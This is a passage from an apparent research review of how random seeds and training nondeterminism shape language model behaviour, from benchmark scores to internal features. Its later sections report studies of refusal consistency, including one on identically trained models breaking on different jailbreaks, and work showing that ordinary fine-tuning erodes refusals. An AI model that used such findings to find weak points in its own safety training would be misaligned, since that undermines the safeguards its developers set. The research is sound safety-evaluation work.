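Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

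| Model size (weights) | Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Near 0% in one cluster, 25% or more in the other |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | About 25% or more in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | About 25% or more in all runs |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model near 0% isn't giving its answers in the required format. The clusters mainly separate runs that relearned this format from runs that did not. Following the format is a much simpler skill than answering the questions.

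The larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference between them. The larger model's runs also split into two clusters when the data contained fewer MMLU questions, though that test had only 20 runs per mixture. More weights or more training seem to have moved the split to a different mixture without eliminating it. Because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights in the other layers, the experiment provides little evidence about how much independently pretrained models would differ.

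### Checking that the clusters are real

The scoring can also make models appear to cluster. An answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, this rises to 67%. Moderate differences in skill could therefore look like a division between models that can add and models that can't.

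Zhao and colleagues checked this with a measure that has no such threshold. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, and then averaged over the test set:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i L_i(x)$$

$X$ is the set of test problems and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of the correct answer to problem $x$. This error changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. Taking the maximum also keeps a rare mistake from disappearing in an average over many easy digits. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs did too, but less clearly, because the failed runs were more spread out.

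In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the clusters also remained when the researchers measured the loss on MMLU answers. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results are from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU data, results this far from a single peak would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

In some cases, including among runs of the larger model, clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. Two runs with the same accuracy can thus differ in how much probability they give the right answers, and some of the larger model's apparent consistency may come from the choice of measure. The ordinary training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so a developer who monitored only that loss would not have seen that the runs were dividing into groups.

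### Does scale remove the differences?

The addition and MMLU results suggest that differences between runs might disappear as models grow. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found further support for this in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from many seeds. They tested ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, a model saw a sequence ending in 8, 9, then the same sequence without the 9, and had to supply the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models succeeded at 160 million weights and at 410 million, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

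The ability appeared suddenly in each run, when certain attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. To test whether this was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the ability. They suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to succeed. If every head had a 5% chance, for example, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 64 heads 96% of the time. They limit their conclusions to elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights.

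There is also a mathematical argument that large networks should agree. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement between two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ as the average squared difference between their predictions, $D$. If $\bar f$ is the average of the two models and MSE is the mean squared error, then

$$D = 2\left[\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\right]$$

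If the two models disagree a lot, averaging them must therefore reduce the error a lot. But the average of two networks of size $n$ is itself a network of size $2n$, so it can't beat the best network of that size. Write $R_n$ for the lowest error that any network of size $n$ can reach. If both models come within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

$$D \le 4\,(R_n - R_{2n} + \varepsilon)$$

Once doubling the size barely reduces the error, all networks close to the best possible must make similar predictions, however different their weights are.

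However, $D$ is an average over in-distribution inputs, so like an ordinary test score it can miss disagreement on rare ones. If two networks give opposite answers, 1 and 0, on one input in 10,000, this adds only 0.0001 to $D$. In the question task, sentences on which the rules give different answers never occur in the training questions, so $D$ places no limit on disagreement over the sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing. The observation that larger models converge in their predictions has the same limitation when researchers measure convergence on familiar inputs.

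Zhao and colleagues tested how model size affects which rule a model learns when two rules fit the data. They trained models on the question task for twice as long as Qin and colleagues had, with 80 seeds and interrupting clauses in 90% of the repeated statements. The three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on the unfamiliar questions. Most of the six-layer models reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. The larger models differed more from one another here than the smaller ones did, because they had enough capacity to apply a rule consistently but different runs learned different rules. Even when every repeated statement had an interrupting clause, some runs learned the linear rule. The researchers suggest this happened because the statements were not varied enough.

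Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, report something similar with strings of parentheses. In their training data, every string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify the strings correctly by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis. The two rules give different answers on a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

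Researchers in one study trained 90 transformers at each of three depths, and all scored at least 99% on familiar strings. The one-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Of the three-layer models, 13 correctly rejected at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings, as a nesting rule would, while 20 rejected fewer than 10%, as a counting rule would. The two-layer models leaned more toward nesting than the three-layer ones, so the odds of learning nesting did not rise steadily with depth.

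These 90 models also differed in their number of attention heads and in weight decay, so chance accounts for only part of the spread. Weight decay, which developers normally choose for other reasons, had a particularly clear effect on the one-layer models. All of those trained with it counted, while 18 of 30 trained without it judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, even though they classified familiar strings correctly.

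Increasing model size can also raise the odds of a bad outcome. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses 20 seeds per condition to estimate how often pretraining fails when the text contains noise. A run failed if its loss rose well above its previous low and stayed there. No run on clean text failed at any model size, but with noise added, larger models were more likely to fail.

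In much larger models, the same training can produce one behavior consistently across seeds while another varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three seeds of a 36-billion-weight model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. All three reasoned in Greek, but they left out the requested final line in 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers. The training examples directly demonstrated Greek reasoning, which may be why no seed departed from it. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a seed would do as badly as the second, since one such result in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%.

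Scale therefore seems to remove differences between runs for skills with one right answer that a larger model can reach more easily, such as repetition and adding long numbers. Training on these skills rewards every run for moving toward the same solution. When several rules earn the same reward, a larger model may learn its rule more thoroughly, but different runs may still learn different rules.

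Larger training sets might still settle such choices, because natural text contains many sentences that a narrow dataset leaves out. Earlier work cited by Qin and colleagues found that transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text learned the hierarchical rule for questions. By the same reasoning, a larger network alone probably would not settle which rule a run learns in the earlier example, where the dangerous requests are also rude. Adding polite dangerous requests to the training data would address the ambiguity directly, and pretraining on text that distinguishes danger from rudeness might also help.

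## Language models pretrained repeatedly on the same data

Measuring how much pretraining itself leaves to chance requires pretraining a model from scratch several times on the same data.

Few groups pretrain a language model repeatedly on the same data, because it is expensive. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained one size of BERT 25 times, and each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) pretrained a 7-billion-weight model ten times. Each run took 256 GPUs about 60 hours, or roughly 153,000 GPU-hours for all ten. These models were each trained on only 210 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion for Olmo 3.

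Three other suites use smaller models. *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), adds nine new seeds to each of five sizes of Pythia. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets to test how well small experiments predict which data will suit a larger model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) released 20 runs of a 1-billion-weight model.

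| Suite | Model size (weights) | Runs per set-up | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | One size of BERT | 25 | Initialization and data order |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Initialization |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 | Initialization and data order |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion | 3 | Initialization and data order |
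| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | Initialization in ten runs, data order in the other ten |

DataDecide is the largest of these, with 1,050 models, but it has three complete runs only for the 1-billion-weight models. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training. A suite with only three runs can easily miss a rare outcome, since one that occurs in 10% of runs has a 27% chance of appearing in any of the three.

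### Similar scores, different answers

The Pythia models train on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. In PolyPythias, a new seed changes the starting weights and also reshuffles the documents before they are cut into training sequences. With two exceptions, the ten models of each size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

Their individual answers differed much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

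$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on 62.5% of questions.

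That is still far more agreement than unrelated errors would give. Two models that each got a random half of the questions right would agree on only a third of them, which gives a kappa of about 0.11.

More training did not bring the runs closer together on this measure. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The researchers suspect the early peak occurred because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers. Later in training, each run's answers became steadily more like its own final answers, so the runs were settling on different sets of answers.

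The two exceptions both had 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was unusually low. To see when they went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two exceptions skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one.

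The outliers' weights looked unusual long before their accuracy dropped. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so it would not have saved much computing time. Two bad runs in ten are compatible with a true failure rate between about 3% and 56%.

### When runs agree on the next word

Kappa compares only the options that models choose. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that models assign to the next token. Their measure is based on the expected divergence between two runs:

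$$D = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\sum_{s} p_\theta(s\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s\mid c)}\right]$$

$c$ is the preceding text, $s$ is a possible next token, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two runs with different seeds. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one run gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the other run gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09 nats. If it gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.83 nats.

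The researchers estimated $D$ for five of the PolyPythias seeds on 4,662 tokens of text. It went through four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens are still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
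| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | To make better use of text much further back |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while they were becoming less similar across runs. At step 256, the predictions were similar but poor, because every run predicted common words such as "the" almost regardless of what came before. Once the runs started to use context, each improved in a different way. The timing of these changes may partly reflect the training schedule, since the step size was still rising during the early phases.

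Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The five seeds included one of the two outliers at 410 million weights, so the result for that size probably understates how much normal runs agree.

Runs reconverged closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they began. Ordinary text contains many function words, so averaging over it can make two runs look more alike than they are on the words that carry most of the content.

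### Larger models and newer suites

At 7 billion weights, average scores were also similar across runs. Madaan and colleagues tested their ten models on 13 benchmarks, including these:

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 |
| MMLU, scoring the answer text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 |
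| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 |

The scores varied most on the smallest tests. In all but one row, the variation was less than independent errors could produce, so it isn't evidence that some runs were better than others. The exception is MMLU with lettered options, where independent guessing would give a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. All ten models were close to chance on this version, and different runs may have favored different letters. When the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, accuracy rose and most of the variation disappeared.

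All ten models saw the data in the same order, so only the initialization varied in these runs. In DataDecide, where the order varied too, the standard deviation across runs of 1-billion-parameter models reached 2 points for some datasets.

Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to estimate this noise with less compute. They found that the benchmarks whose scores vary between seeds are largely the same ones whose scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run. The variation between checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in initialization noise and 86% in data-order noise. A developer with one run can therefore roughly estimate how noisy a score is. But if runs split into separate clusters, as some did in the experiments on data and model size, the checkpoints of one run would probably all belong to the same cluster, and the estimate would miss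 the variation between clusters.

Some experiments from 2026 also repeat pretraining, mainly to check whether a change to the data has a reliable effect:

- *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages, with five seeds of a 400-million-weight model for each. The worst run on one dataset scored higher than the best run on the other (0.148 against 0.145), so here the data mattered more than the seed.
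- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short period of training on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary pretraining. Three ordinary runs with 3 billion weights averaged 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% on a set of benchmarks, and the extra training raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. On a grammar test, however, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair of runs could have suggested either harm or benefit.
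- *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports much less consistent results from similar training in several languages. With most set-ups, the gains varied widely across three runs.

### Do the runs differ in gender bias, or are the tests weak?

The gender-bias scores of the PolyPythias models varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests having few questions, some of them poorly written, rather than to real differences in bias.

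Weak tests can increase the measured variation between runs. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the full HellaSwag test with 100 of its questions, the standard deviation between the scores of the same ten runs rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points, averaged over training.

The MultiBERTs, by contrast, provide some evidence that the pretraining seed affects how a model associates gender with occupations. For each of the 25 pretraining runs, Sellam and colleagues kept the pretrained BERT fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it five separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then tested whether the system linked "he" and "she" to 60 occupations in line with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. Accuracy was about 62.6% for every pretraining run, but the correlation with the employment figures ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Retraining the classifier explained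 some of this range, but the pretraining seed also contributed substantially.

The two explanations are compatible. With 60 occupations, a correlation of 0.42, the average here, has a standard error of about 0.11. If every run had the same underlying bias plus random deviations for particular occupations, 25 runs would typically range from about 0.2 to 0.6. The actual range was somewhat wider, which is weak evidence that the strength of the stereotype really differed between runs. Much of the variation could still be specific to these 60 occupations. The correlation was positive in every run, so the training set-up seems to have determined the direction of the bias, while its measured strength depended partly on the seed.

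Changing the data had a clearer effect. The researchers trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most individual models improved.

They also pretrained 25 new models entirely on the altered text, and the average fell further, to 0.19. To test whether this improvement was real, they repeatedly drew random samples of both the pretraining runs and the occupations and recalculated the difference each time. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but it would have looked highly significant (p = 0.005) if they had sampled only the runs and treated the 60 occupations as fixed. Comparing models' values therefore requires enough test questions as well as enough runs.

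### What matches inside the models

Training runs that behave similarly could be processing inputs in similar ways internally, or they could be using different methods that give the same answers. Comparing individual neurons shows that most neurons in one run have no close counterpart in another.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together. By this measure, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model had a clear match across runs, compared with about 4% in the small model.

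The neurons that did match usually had a clear function. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that more than 80% remain matched at later checkpoints, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

The lack of matching neurons doesn't mean that the models represent different information, since two networks can spread the same information across their neurons in different ways. Researchers therefore often use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how two models arrange a set of tokens relative to one another. Let $H$ and $H'$ be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per token and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

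$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H'^{\mathsf T}H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\mathsf T}H\rVert_F\;\lVert H'^{\mathsf T}H'\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is just a rotated or rescaled version of the other. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) cautions that a high score does not identify which features two models share.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), five models trained on simple stories with different seeds had an average centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.90. CKA measures how similar two networks' internal representations are, with a maximum of 1. Two networks with random, untrained weights scored 0.67, so the architecture and the input text alone produce much of the similarity.

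Other methods also show broad similarity across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract information such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic from the models' activations, and the classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four training runs of a small model produced very similar large-scale structure, although only two went through a particular stage of development.

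### When the tool depends on its own seed

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to study the internals of language models, but these tools can make two models look more different than they are. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network trained on the activations of an already trained model. It learns a large set of "features", directions in the space of activations, and approximates each activation as a combination of a few of them. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as adverbs of frequency.

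The autoencoder also starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of one Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched the two sets of features as closely as possible, and only 42% of the pairs were similar enough to count as the same feature. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so one autoencoder can miss features that another finds.

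The language model was identical in each comparison, so these differences come from the autoencoders. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two pretraining runs, a feature for flattery might appear in only one of them, but the same thing could happen with two autoencoders trained on a single run. Measuring how much autoencoders trained on the same run differ gives a baseline for comparing the models.

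Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Most features appeared either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information needed to predict the next token. The unstable ones activated less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

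Even the unstable features were not pure noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder, though each autoencoder divided it up differently. *Aligned Training* (2026) presents a change to the training method that makes autoencoders with different seeds more alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds.

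### What base models can show about values

The models in these suites are base models, trained only to continue text, not to refuse requests or act as an assistant. Given a request for dangerous instructions, a base model might continue with the instructions, a refusal or more questions of the same kind, depending on what usually follows such text in its training data. Differences in refusal rates between base models would therefore be hard to interpret as differences in values.

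Base models can show what differences exist before post-training. If runs differ in their associations, as the MultiBERTs may in the strength of their gender stereotypes, post-training might remove those differences, leave them in place or amplify them. The accuracy and next-word experiments can't show which would happen, and similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that two base models would develop the same values.

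A direct test requires comparing the models after post-training. Researchers have since done this with some DataDecide models by giving them safety training. Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training requires several pretraining runs and several post-training runs from each, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT.

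## Refusals in identically trained language models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports a direct test of whether separate pretraining runs lead to different refusals. The researchers gave safety training to base models from the DataDecide suite and measured how consistently the resulting models refused.

The researchers used DataDecide models trained on 25 pretraining datasets, with three models per dataset. Each model has 1 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The three models for each dataset differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets both the initialization and the data order. The researchers post-trained each of these 75 base models twice on the same data, using two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which gave them 150 models. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000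 example conversations, of which 110,800 taught the model how to handle unsafe or borderline requests. Direct preference optimization followed, with about 378,000 pairs of answers.

Each model then responded to each of 3,212 harmful requests 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. A separate model judged which of the roughly 9.6 million responses were refusals. I will call each model's list of 3,212 refusal rates its refusal pattern.

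### How alike the refusal patterns are

The researchers compared two models by correlating their refusal patterns. With 20 answers per request, an estimate of a true refusal rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

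Here $r$ is the measured correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities. Each model's reliability is calculated from the correlation between the rates from its odd-numbered answers and those from its even-numbered answers. If this correlation is $h$, the reliability of all 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$, so an $h$ of 0.90 gives a reliability of about 0.95. A corrected correlation of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself when asked again.

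| What two models share, besides post-training data | Pairs | Average corrected correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
| Pretraining data only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The averages were in this order for all 25 datasets.

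The models still shared most of their refusal pattern. If each pattern is the sum of independent parts, the correlations imply that about 78% of its variance is common to all the models. The particular pretraining run is the largest source of difference and accounts for 17%, while the pretraining data accounts for 3% and the order of the post-training examples for 2%.

Only seven requests, about 0.2% of the total, were refused at least 90% of the time by one run and at most 10% of the time by another run on the same data. Moderate differences were more common. For one dataset, the published figures imply that two runs' refusal rates on the same request typically differed by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for two models built on the same run. Runs agreed more on a separate set of plainly worded harmful requests, where the correlation between runs on the same data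 was 0.890.

The differences were mostly moderate but very consistent. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and tried to use refusal patterns alone to identify the model that shared its pretraining run but had a different post-training seed. They succeeded all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests.

The small effect of the pretraining data may not hold for more varied datasets, since several of the 25 were filtered versions or mixtures of one another. The data had an unusually large effect for one very heavily filtered dataset, almost as large as the effect of the run. Its models correlated at 0.794 between runs but at only 0.647 with models from other datasets.

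The automatic judge also made many mistakes, mostly by missing refusals. It labeled 53% of the answers as non-refusals, but correcting for its errors with human labels lowered this to about 28% and barely changed the correlations. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. Models from the same run were again more alike than models from different runs. The gap was 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's, both without correcting for sampling noise.

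### The same seed, run again

To separate the effect of the seed from that of hardware nondeterminism, the researchers pretrained one of the DataDecide models two more times with its original seed. Each rerun took about four days on eight GPUs. They then post-trained each rerun with four seeds.

Models from different runs with this seed correlated at 0.844. For the same dataset, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Hardware and software differences alone therefore lowered the correlation by about four fifths as much as a new seed did.

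The two reruns used the same type of GPU and the same software, but they correlated with each other at 0.851, hardly more than with the original (0.839 and 0.842). The change of equipment therefore doesn't explain the differences, and ordinary hardware nondeterminism seems to be enough to cause them.

The weights of same-seed runs diverge quickly. In a short test, the weights of two such runs differed by about 0.00025% of their size after the first step and about 2% after 100 steps. By step 2,500, the first full rerun was 86% as far from the original as runs with different seeds are from each other, and it was 94% as far when it ended after 69,369 steps. The rerun still predicted new text about as well as the original.

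It is unclear whether sharing a seed makes refusals more alike. Agreement was 0.030 higher between runs with the same seed than between runs with different seeds. The choice of test requests would not explain a gap that large, but the comparison included only three pairs of pretraining runs of each kind. On harmless requests, however, which test for unnecessary refusals, same-seed runs agreed less than different-seed runs (0.819 against 0.851).

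The researchers also pretrained two models, each with the initialization of one DataDecide run and the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initialization, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. This is consistent with the single-bit experiments on small networks, since a shared initialization should do little to make two models similar if a tiny disturbance can change the outcome of training. With so few runs, though, the test could have missed a small effect.

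Post-training was far less sensitive. The researchers post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds but divided the work among the GPUs differently, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The final weights differed, but the corrected correlation between the old and new refusal patterns was 0.9999. This fits the earlier finding that networks are usually much more stable when training starts from pretrained weights.

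### Which requests, and how often

A correlation between refusal patterns doesn't measure the overall level of refusal. If one model refuses three requests 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and another refuses them 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, their patterns correlate perfectly even though the second model is more cautious. The researchers therefore analyzed the overall refusal rate separately and found that the pretraining data affected it much more than it affected the pattern.

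| Source | Share of the refusal pattern (rough calculation above) | Share of the variance in overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 78% | Not applicable |
| Pretraining data | 3% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17% | 32% |
| Order of post-training examples | 2% | 19% |

The data strongly affected how often a model refused but had little effect on which requests it refused. The order of the post-training examples also affected the overall rate more than which requests were refused. It seems to make a model slightly more or less cautious generally, without changing its pattern of refusals much.

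These shares are very imprecise. With only 25 datasets, the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. Using a different judge model lowered the data's share to 23% and raised the run's to 49%. On harmless requests, the run explained 72% of the variance in how often models refused, and the data explained only 12%.

The differences in overall refusal rate were small in absolute terms. On the original judge's scale, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs on the same dataset and 2.1 between post-training seeds. These differences are still enough to mislead a developer who trains one model on each of two datasets to see which leads to more refusals. In 23% of such comparisons, the dataset whose single model refused more had the lower average refusal rate across all six of its models. Training three runs per dataset instead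 of one would reduce the typical error from 3.4 points to 2.0.

### Changing what comes after, or just before

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took the three base models pretrained on one dataset and replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources. New models that shared a pretraining run were again more alike (0.966) than those that shared only the pretraining data (0.788).

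Refusals correlated at only 0.558 between models built on the same pretraining run with different safety examples. Replacing about 13% of the fine-tuning examples therefore changed the refusal pattern much more than a new pretraining run did, and it roughly halved the rate of non-refusals. Nearly all of the drop in correlation came from test requests drawn from the same source as some of the removed examples, so those examples probably caused much of the models' behavior on those requests. The finding that the run matters more than the data thus applies to pretraining data, with post-training held fixed.

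The text used at the very end of pretraining can also affect a model's refusals, and the effect sometimes shows only later. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was text about unsafe requests that included critiques of bad answers. All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse.

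At that point the six were almost indistinguishable, within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization with general-purpose data and measured how much refusal each copy lost:

$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy last trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy last trained on safety text. The results varied little across three post-training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.1 points. The gap also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead. The other four sources did little or nothing to reduce the loss of refusals, and the safety text reduced it only when it came last. The effect almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens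 made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the training so far.

The difference in this experiment came from the data, so it isn't evidence about chance. But it shows that models with equal refusal rates after one stage of training can have different rates after the next. Two models from different pretraining runs might likewise refuse equally often after safety training but respond differently to further training, a possibility the experiment with 150 models did not test.

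This could matter when users fine-tune a model further. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two ordinary instruction datasets that contained no safety questions. They used five seeds for each combination and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, so the direction of the change did not depend on the seed.

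The size of the change varied. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the answers to the 440 requests varied independently, each score would have a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, and five scores would typically span less than 5 points. The 9-point gap therefore probably includes a real difference between the runs, although it is the largest of many comparisons. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness was much lower, which again suggests that the data largely determined the outcome.

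Automated scores like these can also vary for reasons unrelated to safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then began answering safety questions with single letters, and the judge model labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. They also found that refusal and harmfulness scores did not agree, and that the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of test or judge. Two models trained with different seeds might therefore get different safety scores because one gives less coherent answers.

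### Only small models so far

The largest models in the DataDecide experiment had 1 billion weights, and current assistants are far more capable. On one dataset, the judge scored the models as refusing only 70% to 78% of the plainly worded harmful requests. The models were also not trained with reinforcement learning.

Smaller models give little indication of how the result would change with size. The gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which might suggest that runs become more alike as models grow. But the sizes are hard to compare because, by the judge's count, the smallest models refused only about 22% of the time and the largest 51%. When the researchers counted harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the gap grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165.

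Training runs of larger models probably agree more on clear cases, as they do on other tasks with one right answer, but scale alone might not make them agree on borderline requests.

### A value, or the uneven edge of one?

The differences between pretraining runs meet part of the first section's definition of a value. They persist when the researchers ask again and when the post-training examples come in a new order. But a value should also persist when the wording changes, and the evidence suggests that these differences do not.

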